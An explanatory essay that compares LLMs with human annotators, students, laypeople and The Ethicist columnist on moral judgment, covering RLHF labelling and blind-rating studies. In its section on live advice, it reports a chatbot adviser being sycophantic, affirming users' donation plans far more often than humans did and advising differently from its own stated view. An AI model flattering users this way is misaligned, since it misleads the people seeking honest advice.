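# Do Language Models Already Judge Value Questions Better Than Typical Human Annotators?

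## What is being compared, and why it matters for training data

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from large amounts of text, and developers then train them further on human judgments of which answers are good. People ask these models moral questions as well as factual ones. In *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, an article that Scientific American published in July 2024, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart called their moral reasoning "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human". He argued that a person can read only so many books and experience only so many social situations, whereas an LLM has been trained on most of the internet.

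Models' wide reading is a reason to expect good moral reasoning from them, but their reasoning still has to be measured. To support the claim, a study would have to specify which people make up the average and what they were doing when they reasoned, such as writing a considered answer or clicking through a batch of labels. It would also need a measure of moral reasoning that does more than record which answers people like. The models would then have to score well above those people on cases that were not in their training data.

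A value question asks what is right, fair, harmful or good, and facts alone do not settle it. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot whether she should lie to her brother for their mother. The mother wants him to be told that her savings are gone so that he will stop asking her for loans, and he shouted at her the last time she refused. A bank statement would show how much money the mother has, but it would not help the daughter decide whether to lie.

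### From an annotator's answer to a trained model

Developers pay people called annotators to write, compare and label text for training and testing models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described the three-step method that became standard. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, which preceded ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text.

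Suppose one of these contractors receives the daughter's message. The contractor can write the reply that the model ought to give, called a demonstration, which the developers train the model to imitate. OpenAI's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. In another session, the contractor ranks several replies that the model has produced, between four and nine at OpenAI. Every pair in the ranking yields a preference label, a record of which of two answers a judge thought better, so a ranking of nine replies yields 36 labels.

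The preference labels train a separate reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the recorded preferences as well as possible. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that learned from demonstrations. This step uses no new human labels, so the contractor's view about lying to the brother now affects the language model through the reward model's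 scores.

None of these steps tests whether the contractor was right. The reward model learns to predict a preference, and Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer need only be better than the others on the screen. At OpenAI, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In an experiment that split the annotators into groups, reward models predicted the preferences of annotators whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of annotators left out with 69.6%. So most of what the models learned was common to these annotators, whether or not it was sound. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly labelers and researchers, and not to human values at large. OpenAI also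 made some of the value judgments itself, putting helpfulness first during training and then having annotators put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Random errors differ from annotator to annotator and tend to cancel when developers pool the labels, but pooling preserves systematic errors, which annotators share. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", meaning it has much random error and little systematic error, while labels from AI models are the reverse. "Low-bias" seems to understate the systematic error in human data, since Lambert's book also traces models' long-windedness and flattery partly to annotators' tastes.

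By Lambert's account, text written by stronger models has largely replaced human demonstrations, but leading labs still treat human preference labels as a competitive advantage. A human label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. If models judge value questions better than annotators do, developers are paying at least a hundred times as much for worse labels. But if models are only better at sounding thoughtful, switching to AI labels would train the next model to sound thoughtful rather than to judge well.

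### Which people the models are up against

Most of these comparisons use specific groups of people rather than "an average human." Crowdworkers are annotators recruited through online marketplaces and usually paid per task. Trained annotators have learned a labeling guide and work under supervision over many items. OpenAI's contractors, for example, had an onboarding process, detailed written instructions and a chat room for questions. Laypeople are people without professional training in ethics. Some studies use students, who may know the labeling task well or hardly at all, and a few recruit professional ethicists.

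The groups are easy to confuse because they overlap. Most crowdworkers are laypeople, but a crowdworker hurrying through a batch works under different conditions from a layperson writing one considered answer, and careless work is a known problem in paid labeling. A model's judgment could be better than the crowdworker's label but worse than the answer the same person would give with ten minutes and a reason to care.

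The comparison also depends on how the human answers are selected. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six LLMs with members of the public recruited online. Its first experiment collected four to six human answers to each moral scenario and kept only the best one, which makes the models' frequent wins more impressive than wins against an average answer would be. Even so, the paper calls beating the general public "a relatively low bar". A second experiment added moral philosophers, but lay raters did not score them above the laypeople on any of five dimensions. The ratings don't show whether the philosophers reasoned no better about these everyday cases, which is the paper's interpretation, or whether the lay raters could not see the difference.

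Other results show that the choice of comparison group can change the verdict. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), models agreed with experts more closely than crowdworkers did on every component where the experts substantially agreed among themselves. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), two student assistants and three experts received the same instructions as the models and marked which of 150 passages were moralizing. The students, who had a few months' experience, marked 23–24% of the passages, while the experts averaged 38%, and the models' labels were closer to the students'. A model that matches a student assistant may therefore miss many passages that an expert would mark.

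### Detecting, predicting and judging

Marking passages as moralizing means detecting moral content in a text, which doesn't require deciding what is right. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) also tests detection, specifically how well LLMs identify the moral values that a text expresses. A good detector would flag honesty and loyalty in the daughter's message, and could do so perfectly without judging whether she should lie.

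Predicting what people would say is a separate task. The right output might be that seven in ten readers would excuse the lie, which a survey could confirm. Kilov and colleagues use an analogy from mathematics to explain why this falls short of moral reasoning. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so its accuracy would not make it good at mathematics. A reward model similarly predicts people's judgments, and the better it gets, the more closely it reproduces any errors its annotators share.

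Judging what is right means answering the daughter. Hagendorff's claim is about this task, but much of the evidence people cite for or against it comes from the other two tasks, where an answer key is easier to get.

### Four yardsticks

Researchers who do test judgment have no agreed way to score it. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of LLMs and counted the share that used each measure. Many papers use more than one, so the shares overlap.

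The commonest measure, in 52 papers (75%), is a match with reference labels, which often come from crowdworkers. Researchers typically take the majority label for each case and count how often the model agrees. This has a built-in ceiling. A model can match the majority more often than a single annotator does, but it can never beat the majority, because the majority is the answer key. Snoswell and colleagues also doubt that the key deserves its name. Reasonable people disagree about most hard moral cases, and pooling their views can produce a set of opinions that contradicts itself. Suppose three annotators consider the daughter's message:

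- One thinks the brother is a threat and that a threat justifies the lie, so the lie is fine.
- Another agrees that he is a threat but thinks no threat justifies lying to family, so the lie is wrong.
- The last thinks a threat would justify the lie but sees none in a single bout of shouting, so the lie is wrong.

By majority vote, the brother is a threat, a threat justifies the lie, and the lie is wrong, which is a contradiction. Some researchers design their studies with this problem in mind. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares people's and models' reasons as well as their verdicts, treats the majority label as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

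Readers can compare answers and say which is better without an answer key. In a blind rating, they aren't told who or what wrote each answer. A machine passes the comparative Moral Turing Test if readers judge its moral statements to be at least as good as a person's. Only seven of the 69 papers (10%) used any form of Moral Turing Test, but the evidence reported alongside Hagendorff's remark came from two studies of this general kind, in which people rated AI advice against a newspaper ethicist's. In the same Scientific American article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that an evaluator reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that took long and earnest thought. His objection applies to any hurried rating, whether it favors the AI or the person.

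Experts can instead assess the reasoning behind a verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found 27 papers (39%) that scored the quality of reasoning, though crowdworkers did the scoring in some of them. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) focuses on the process of reasoning rather than the conclusion. It has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts, according to MINT Lab's overview of such tests, *Language Model Moral Competence*. Assessing reasoning suits questions with several defensible answers, but it requires trusting the experts' idea of good reasoning.

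Twenty-eight papers (41%) examined consistency across equivalent questions, which can be measured without an answer key or a panel. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) states that if two prompts preserve the same morally relevant structure, a model should pick out substantially the same moral features in both. However, the philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote a *Nature* paper with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes in UAB Reporter (2026) a case where models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply.

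A labeler's reasons matter for training data because a developer who wants a million labels cannot check them all. A correct label is just as useful if the labeler had no idea why it was correct, but the developer needs some reason to expect the unchecked labels to be correct too. May and his co-authors separate moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that performance will hold up at scale.

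But consistency alone is not enough. A model that always advised telling the truth would be consistent and often wrong. Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes research in which older chatbots rated tragic tradeoffs as very difficult and then made the same choice in almost every trial. David Kidd, commenting on the work, took this to mean that their ambivalence was superficial. He may be right, although a person can also find a decision agonizing and make it the same way every time.

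The daughter might receive two answers. A model writes five warm paragraphs, names honesty and loyalty as the values in tension, advises against the lie and suggests that the mother explain her decision to her son over a family dinner. A layperson writes two lines: tell him, because your mother is afraid of him, and make sure she isn't alone the next time he asks. Readers might well prefer the model's answer, but it would fail against the labels if four out of five annotators had marked the lie as acceptable. An ethicist might mark it down because the daughter had mentioned the shouting, and the dinner would expose her mother to it again. The model would also fail on consistency if the daughter later asked whether she could cover for her mother and it said yes. The layperson might have been just as inconsistent, but was asked only once.

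## Blind ratings of moral explanations by AI and by laypeople

In a Turing Test, human judges question a computer and a person without knowing which is which, and the computer passes if they can't tell the two apart. In 2000, the philosophers Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test, which limits the conversation to morality. Its appeal was that judges could decide whether a machine had passed without first settling which ethical theory is correct.

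Talking well about morality is different from behaving well, so they also described a version of the test about behavior. *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (Thomas and Hussain, 2023) explains that the judge in this version reads one description of a person's morally significant actions and one of a machine's, then tries to pick out the machine. A machine that never broke a promise would fail this test because its better behavior would make it easy to pick out.

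Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed the comparative Moral Turing Test to remove this flaw. The judge only says whether one of the two respondents is less moral than the other, and no longer has to guess which is the machine. Thomas and Hussain object that these tests still examine talk about actions rather than the actions themselves.

### GPT-4 against the best of 68 students

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of both tests. They used GPT-4, then the most powerful model behind ChatGPT.

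The study used ten short scenarios. Five described moral transgressions, which harm someone, such as holding a passerby at gunpoint or shooting a dog. The other five described breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters then picked the best passages, looking for a minimum length, at least one moral reason, general quality and a position they agreed with.

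The researchers kept GPT-4's first answer to each scenario, without any such selection. They capped the length because its uncapped answers ran much longer than the students'. Even with the cap, GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. The researchers also corrected grammar in both sets of answers and deleted phrases like "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

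The final analysis included 286 US adults from an online research marketplace, sampled to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They saw each pair of passages side by side, with no authors named, and answered ten questions about it, such as which response they agreed with more and which responder was more virtuous. They could also choose "no preference". The researchers had not mentioned computers, and when they asked afterwards who had written the passages, only seven raters suggested a non-human source, so the rating was effectively blind.

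Each choice of the AI passage counted as −1, each choice of the student's passage as +1 and each "no preference" as 0. A rater's total for one quality could run from −10, if the rater chose the AI passage every time, to +10. The median score across all ten qualities was −1.40. The mean for agreement was −2.10, so the average rater chose the AI passage about two more times in ten pairs than the student's. If raters had never chosen "no preference", the split would be roughly six to four. The last column below gives this split for the other qualities.

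| Quality | Mean score | Pairs won by AI and by human, if no ties |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | −2.96 | 6.5 to 3.5 |
| More rational | −2.40 | 6.2 to 3.8 |
| Agree with more | −2.10 | 6.1 to 3.9 |
| More trustworthy | −1.54 | 5.8 to 4.2 |
| More virtuous | −1.17 | 5.6 to 4.4 |
| Fairer | −1.12 | 5.6 to 4.4 |
| Better person | −1.08 | 5.5 to 4.5 |
| More compassionate | 0.01 | 5.0 to 5.0 |

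The ratings for bias and emotionality also showed no reliable difference. GPT-4 passed the comparative test, with its widest lead on intelligence and rationality. On the qualities closest to moral character, such as virtue and being a better person, its lead was about one pair in ten.

Aharoni and colleagues report an effect size of r = −0.64, which is large by the usual conventions. This is compatible with the narrow margins in the table because r reflects how consistently raters favored the AI, not by how much. It is the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of raters, and the test uses ranks, so halving every rater's score would leave r unchanged. Most raters favored GPT-4, but usually by only one or two pairs.

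GPT-4's result is stronger than the margins suggest, because its first attempts beat the best of the students' answers. But the experiment didn't compare GPT-4 with annotators. The human writers were students explaining their views for a philosophy class. Paid online participants, from a marketplace similar to those where annotators are hired, were relied on to recognize good moral reasoning but wrote none of the passages.

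### Guessing which passage came from the AI

After the quality ratings, the researchers told the raters that a chatbot had written one passage in every pair and asked them to go through the pairs again and identify it. The raters were right about 71% of the time on average, and 80.1% of them were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original kind of Moral Turing Test but passed the comparative one, the combination that Allen, Varner and Zinser had worried about.

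Aharoni and colleagues suggest that raters may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they were better than the students', though they allow for other explanations. Their figures don't fit this suggestion well. Raters preferred GPT-4 more strongly on moral transgressions than on breaches of convention. If quality revealed the source, they should have identified GPT-4 more often on the moral transgressions, but they did so slightly less often, in about 70% of cases compared with 73%. Raters most often cited word choice and length (70% each) as reasons for their guesses, although they gave these explanations after the fact. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the favorable quality ratings to style as well.

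### Easy cases and harder ones

Some of these cases required little judgment. Developers don't need annotators to tell them that armed robbery is wrong, for example. The student wrote that the robbery was wrong because the man "hurt an innocent man" and took a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4's passage gives the same verdict for nearly the same reasons, citing the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy and the cycle of addiction and harm. A rater who prefers GPT-4's passage can therefore only be preferring its explanation, not its judgment.

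Readers are more likely to disagree about the breaches of convention, since some may think that a man who wears a skirt to the office has done nothing wrong. The median preference for GPT-4 was weaker in these cases (−0.40 on a scale from −5 to +5) than in the moral ones (−0.90). Aharoni and colleagues think GPT-4 may have given more impartial and nuanced justifications when someone was harmed. Alternatively, raters may have disagreed about manners and chosen whichever passage shared their verdict, so that the quality of the writing mattered less.

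In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) used harder cases. They gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two older models in the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Some scenarios had no moral stakes. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The rest were personal dilemmas, in which the decision-maker has to do the harm directly, for instance by pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Another 153 participants then read the answers one at a time, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

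Participants agreed more with human answers on questions without moral stakes, about equally with human and model answers on impersonal dilemmas, and more with model answers on personal dilemmas. Only davinci-003's lead on the personal dilemmas was statistically reliable on its own. Participants knew from the start that an AI might have written any answer, so their ratings were not blind in the way Aharoni's were. They tended to agree less with answers they thought an AI had written.

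The pattern could mean that people value a model's reasoning most when a choice is agonizing, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that the models' judgments may have seemed more reasoned. But their agreement score averages agreement with the yes-or-no verdict and agreement with the reasons for it. In the personal dilemmas, Davinci-003 approved of sacrificing someone less often than the human writers did, and participants tended to reject justifications based on the number of lives saved. The model's higher agreement scores in these cases may therefore be largely due to its rejecting the sacrifice more often. Comparing responses that reach the same verdict would separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the verdict.

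### Advice in a live conversation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people who received advice could question their adviser and push back, unlike readers of a finished passage. Each decision-maker entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and chose in advance how much of a win to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. One group first discussed the choice in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a control group decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including those who served as advisers.

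The researchers truthfully told participants whether they would be talking to an AI or a person, so these ratings weren't blind either. Participants rated the AI advisers 5.8 for rationality and 5.6 for trustworthiness on seven-point scales, compared with 4.5 and 4.4 for the human advisers. They also found the AI's advice more convincing and better overall. These gaps were close to one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

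Donations did not follow the ratings. People who had talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, those who had talked to a person gave £28.30, and those who had received no advice gave £30.40. None of these differences was statistically significant. The data were about five times as likely if AI and human advisers led to equal donations as if they did not. The evidence for no difference between the AI and no advice was weaker, with a ratio of only 2.4, and the experiment was too small to rule out that talking to the AI lowers donations by several pounds.

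The absence of an effect shows that people can find one adviser much more convincing than another without being influenced more by it, so high ratings for persuasiveness are weak evidence even of persuasion. It does not show that the AI's advice was poor, because there was no correct donation and good advice might help someone understand a choice they had already made.

The chat logs help explain the ratings. AI advisers wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while human advisers wrote 65, even though the human conversations lasted about a minute longer. The AI advisers more often gave facts about the charity, were much more likely to justify their recommendations, and suggested a specific amount in 64% of conversations, compared with 33% for the human advisers. The human advisers were online participants doing a paid task for a stranger, and 65 words in five minutes doesn't suggest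 much effort, so the comparison resembles the one between a model and a hurried crowdworker.

The AI was also more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. It affirmed the advisee's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It never openly challenged a plan, though human advisers did so only 3% of the time. Participants noticed the sycophancy and still preferred the AI. Flattery probably explains only part of this preference, because people advised by the AI who found it more agreeable rated its advice only slightly higher (a correlation of 0.25).

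Maier and colleagues also asked the model directly how it would divide the money, and it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it advised participants, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model was accommodating the user's perspective, which makes it hard to say what its own judgment on the donation was. A model that labels text usually receives the item by itself, with no user to accommodate, so good ratings for its advice in conversation are weak evidence about the verdicts it would record as a labeler.

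### How far the GPT-4 result carries over

The preference that Aharoni and colleagues found is not limited to comparisons with students. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared moral explanations from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, with those of a representative sample of Americans, and raters again favored the AI. They found its explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Kilov and colleagues' six models also often beat the best of several answers from the public. Across these experiments, the AI consistently leads laypeople, mostly by a modest margin.

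A study of advice on self-discipline gives a reason to doubt that newer models win by larger margins. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum and collected four replies to each: the comment with the most votes, another highly rated comment, and answers from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. The raters had experience giving advice, for example as teachers, counselors or fitness coaches, and did not know who had written each reply.

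Raters scored both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human comment. The gap widened when they considered long-term benefit, which suggests the AI replies were not merely pleasant to read. But GPT-4o outscored GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better, so a more capable model can get lower ratings for its advice. The requests were about habits and motivation, where people usually know what they should do but struggle to do it, so the results may not hold for questions about what is right.

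Some of the evidence on the moral reasoning of 2026 models comes from a different kind of test. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) revisited MoReBench, a set of moral scenarios with scoring criteria written by expert philosophers. In the original benchmark, models write an open-ended analysis and are scored on how many of the philosophers' points it covers. Zhu and Lazar argued that this comparison was unfair because the philosophers listed everything a good analysis should consider, while the models wrote an answer. They therefore gave the models the philosophers' task of listing those considerations.

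On 100 cases, the lists from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points, according to an AI judge. The same models' open-ended answers had covered 68–72%. The models also raised relevant considerations that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that LLMs reason about morality considerably better than the benchmark suggested.

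The leading models' list-writing result is less impressive because much weaker models did almost as well. Four small models, one with only three billion parameters, covered 81–86% of the philosophers' points. Either listing moral considerations is easy for any language model, or the AI judge counted points as covered too readily. The gap was wider on the open-ended answers, where the small models scored only 54–58%. Those answers are also closer to what a reader rates or a user receives. No laypeople took either version of the test, so it cannot show whether the leading models' advantage over laypeople has grown since GPT-4.

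## AI advice compared with a newspaper ethics column

Three research teams have compared AI advice with The Ethicist, a *New York Times Magazine* column in which Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral dilemmas. One reader asked whether it was all right to lie about how they had lost weight, and another asked whether they could leave a partner who seemed to have dementia before it got worse. Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, has written the column since 2015. In 2024, he won the Kluge Prize, a $500,000 award for scholarship in the humanities and social sciences that has shaped public affairs (Library of Congress, *Kwame Anthony Appiah Awarded Kluge Prize*, 2024).

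Appiah sets a higher standard for comparison than the undergraduates GPT-4 outscored. He described his method in a radio interview, WUKY's *Professor and NYT 'Ethicist' Kwame Anthony Appiah wins Kluge Prize* (2024). He may not know what to advise when he first reads a letter, so he works through the questions his training taught him to ask. He also looks up the relevant facts, which the column's fact-checkers verify, because what someone ought to do depends on what is going on and what will happen next.

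Appiah's answers can't be treated as the correct answers to the questions he receives. National Review's *An Ethically Questionable ‘Ethicist’ at the New York Times* (2024) complains that he gives personal autonomy too much weight. Current Affairs' *The Bourgeois Morality of ‘The Ethicist’* (2024) complains that the column dwells on the problems of the well-off and ignores structural injustice. Appiah told a radio interviewer that an answer need not tell the letter writer what to do, and that it has to interest readers in general. Researchers have asked raters how good or useful his replies are as advice, which is only part of what he was trying to achieve.

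### ChatGPT against ten advice columns

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, took five letters from each of ten columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, had therefore answered only five of the 50 letters. In June 2023, the researchers gave each letter to GPT-4 and kept its first reply. They then showed each of 404 people, recruited on the crowdwork marketplace Mechanical Turk, one letter with the columnist's reply and GPT-4's, both unlabeled. Participants chose which reply was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better overall. They favored GPT-4's replies on all five questions.

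ChatGPT's replies averaged 281 words, about twice the columnists' 142, so the researchers repeated the survey with 401 people and told ChatGPT to stay within the length of the columnist's reply. Participants still preferred ChatGPT's replies, and the test statistics imply that about 73% of them thought ChatGPT's reply was better.

Participants couldn't tell which reply a computer had written, guessing correctly 54% of the time in one survey and 49% in the other. But asked who should answer a question of their own, 77% chose a human in the first survey and 85% in the second. About eight people read each letter in each survey, too few to show how any one columnist, including Appiah, fared.

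### GPT-4o against Appiah

Dillion and colleagues, whose raters had slightly preferred GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans, also compared advice from the newer GPT-4o with the philosopher Appiah's advice on 50 dilemmas from his column. The 900 raters, recruited online, found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, according to Scientific American. The Decoder reported that nuance was the only quality on which they saw no significant difference.

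All the raters were American, and GPT-4o may have read some of the columns during training. *Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions* (2022) includes a dataset of 1,295 of the column's letters with their answers, which shows that the archive is easy to collect. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, as Kumar and colleagues note, and overlapped at least partly with the period from which Dillion and colleagues drew their dilemmas. A model that had memorized Appiah's answer could repeat its substance in new words, and raters would then be comparing two versions of the same answer. Memorization would do more to help a model match Appiah's ratings than exceed them, and it would make the ratings a poor guide to how the model would handle a new letter.

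The same problem affects some of Howe and colleagues' letters, which go back to November 2019.

### Twenty letters that GPT-4 had not seen

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They began with a pilot in the fall of 2023, which Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) describe more fully in a working paper, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* The pilot used 20 letters that The Ethicist published between May and August 2023, and a version of GPT-4 with training data up to September 2021. That data probably included Appiah's older columns, but it couldn't have included his replies to these letters.

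The researchers wanted raters to compare the advice rather than the writing style, so they showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. They adjusted the prompt until GPT-4's replies resembled his in length and paragraphing. GPT-4's replies averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343. The researchers generated only one reply to each letter, so they could not pick the best of several.

In one letter, a man admits he secretly receives $25,000 a month from a trust fund. His spouse of ten years, a doctor who works long hours, believes he is a consultant. GPT-4 replied that the secret was a breach of trust, sympathized with his wish to be loved for himself, and gently encouraged him to tell the truth. Its most specific argument was that the doctor might have worked less if they had known about the money. But the man had written that he repeatedly told his spouse they didn't need to work, and that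 the doctor kept working out of passion for the job. A careful reader might mark GPT-4 down for this oversight, which a hurried reader might not notice.

Three panels judged the replies:

- 100 online participants, who earned $15 each
- 69 MBA students at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, who volunteered
- 18 experts, of whom 17 responded: the panel consisted of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, and the researchers offered each of them $250

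Some members of each panel read one reply at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both replies to a letter and chose the more useful one. The researchers didn't reveal who had written the replies or that an AI was involved, although some students and experts later wrote that they had suspected AI involvement.

The table shows the average scores from the working paper and the forced choices from the published article. The last column converts the article's 95% confidence intervals into percentages. Each interval covers the true preferences reasonably compatible with that panel's choices.

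| Panel | Appiah's average score | GPT-4's average score | Chose GPT-4 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55.5% | 34–75% |
| All three panels | – | – | 57% | 50–64% |

GPT-4's and Appiah's replies scored almost the same within each panel. Meincke and colleagues also combined the panels in a statistical model that accounts for some raters scoring more generously and some letters receiving better advice. GPT-4's replies scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's in this model, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.48. When raters had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4 somewhat more often, but the online participants were the only panel whose preference was statistically significant by itself.

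A small majority can prefer GPT-4's replies even when the scores are equal. Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that everyone might pick the AI's reply in a forced choice even if they thought it was only slightly better. The team also collected scores to measure the difference, and Meincke called the result "a super close tie".

### How carefully the panels read

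The researchers discarded any answer given less than 20 seconds after the letter appeared. In the forced-choice task, this removed 46 of the 309 answers from MBA students (15%), 16 of the 533 from paid online participants (3%) and none of the 110 from experts. The unpaid students at an elite business school therefore rushed more often than the paid workers from an online marketplace. Haste could explain why the students' choices were closest to an even split, since random answers pull any preference toward 50%.

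The twenty-second limit was lenient because it caught only people who could not have read the two replies to a letter, which came to about 660 words. The typical online participant spent 29 minutes on about ten letters and a short survey. That is less than three minutes a letter, roughly enough to read both replies once. The experts took about four minutes a letter. Gary Marcus's objection that quick readers may not appreciate a long-considered answer therefore applies to this study too.

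Terwiesch and Meincke anticipated the objection that random answers would also have produced a tie. They replied that the online participants, whom critics might most suspect of answering at random, were the only panel with a significant preference. The experts were also well paid, and almost all commented on how hard it was to guess which replies came from the AI. These points make random answering an unlikely explanation for the overall result, but they don't show that the raters read closely enough to notice a weak argument.

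### What "on par" means with 17 experts

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people perceive GPT-4's ethical advice as "on par" with an expert's. "On par" could mean that the study found no significant difference, or that it ruled out any difference large enough to matter. The combined scores from the three panels come close to supporting the second, stronger claim. If Appiah's replies were truly better by more than about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale, the results would probably have been different.

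The experts' scores support only the weaker claim. Six experts gave 60 scores in total, each for a single reply. The scores varied so much that the margin of error on the difference between Appiah and GPT-4 would be about ±0.7 points even if all 60 were independent. The near-identical averages of 4.94 and 4.92 are therefore partly luck, and another six experts could easily have put either adviser half a point ahead.

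The other 11 experts made the forced choices, preferring GPT-4 in 61 of 110 cases. If the choices were independent, the interval would run from about 46% to 65%. But each expert made about ten choices, and someone who likes GPT-4's approach to one letter will probably like it in the next. Some letters also drew a clearly better reply from one adviser, which swayed several experts at once. Allowing for both effects widens the interval to 34–75%, so the results are compatible with anything from experts preferring Appiah in two-thirds of cases to their preferring GPT-4 in three-quarters.

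The researchers found most of the panel through their personal networks, and its clergy were all Christian or Jewish. They recruited mainly academics outside the US so that few would know the column. They did not think another panel would have reached a fundamentally different result, but this panel was too small to show that.

A study with a larger group of professionals can still miss moderate differences. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 psychologists and psychotherapists to rate replies to a Swedish newspaper's mental health column without knowing who had written them. The clinicians rated GPT-4's replies above the newspaper experts' on two kinds of empathy. On scientific quality, GPT-4 scored 3.46 out of 5 and the experts 3.21, but the difference was not significant. The researchers had planned for 64 clinicians but ran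 out of time and money, and they calculated that the smaller sample could detect only effects somewhat larger than this one. The clinicians may well have preferred GPT-4 on scientific quality too.

More experts would narrow the intervals, but the comparison also lacks an ordinary person's reply to the same letters, which would show whether the raters could recognize expertise. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, lay raters did not score moral philosophers above other laypeople. If the online participants would also have rated a sensible layperson's reply as highly as Appiah's, GPT-4's tie with him is little evidence that it gives better advice than an annotator would.

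### Whether people accept advice from an AI

In the main experiment, Meincke and colleagues asked whether people would want ethical advice from an AI. A journal had accepted the plan before they collected the data, which limits researchers' freedom to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The final sample was 642 online participants in three groups. Each participant saw five letters from a set of 20 that was the same for all groups.

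| Participants | What they saw | What the researchers asked | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 219 | The letter only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT? | 27.4% |
| 211 | The letter and both replies, with the sources shown | Which piece of advice is more useful to the reader? | 46.8% |
| 212 | The letter and both replies, with the sources hidden | Which piece of advice is more useful to the reader? | 53.7% |

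The last two groups read the same replies and answered the same question, so the difference of about seven percentage points between them must come from the labels or from chance, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.005). People were less likely to choose the AI's advice when they knew where it came from.

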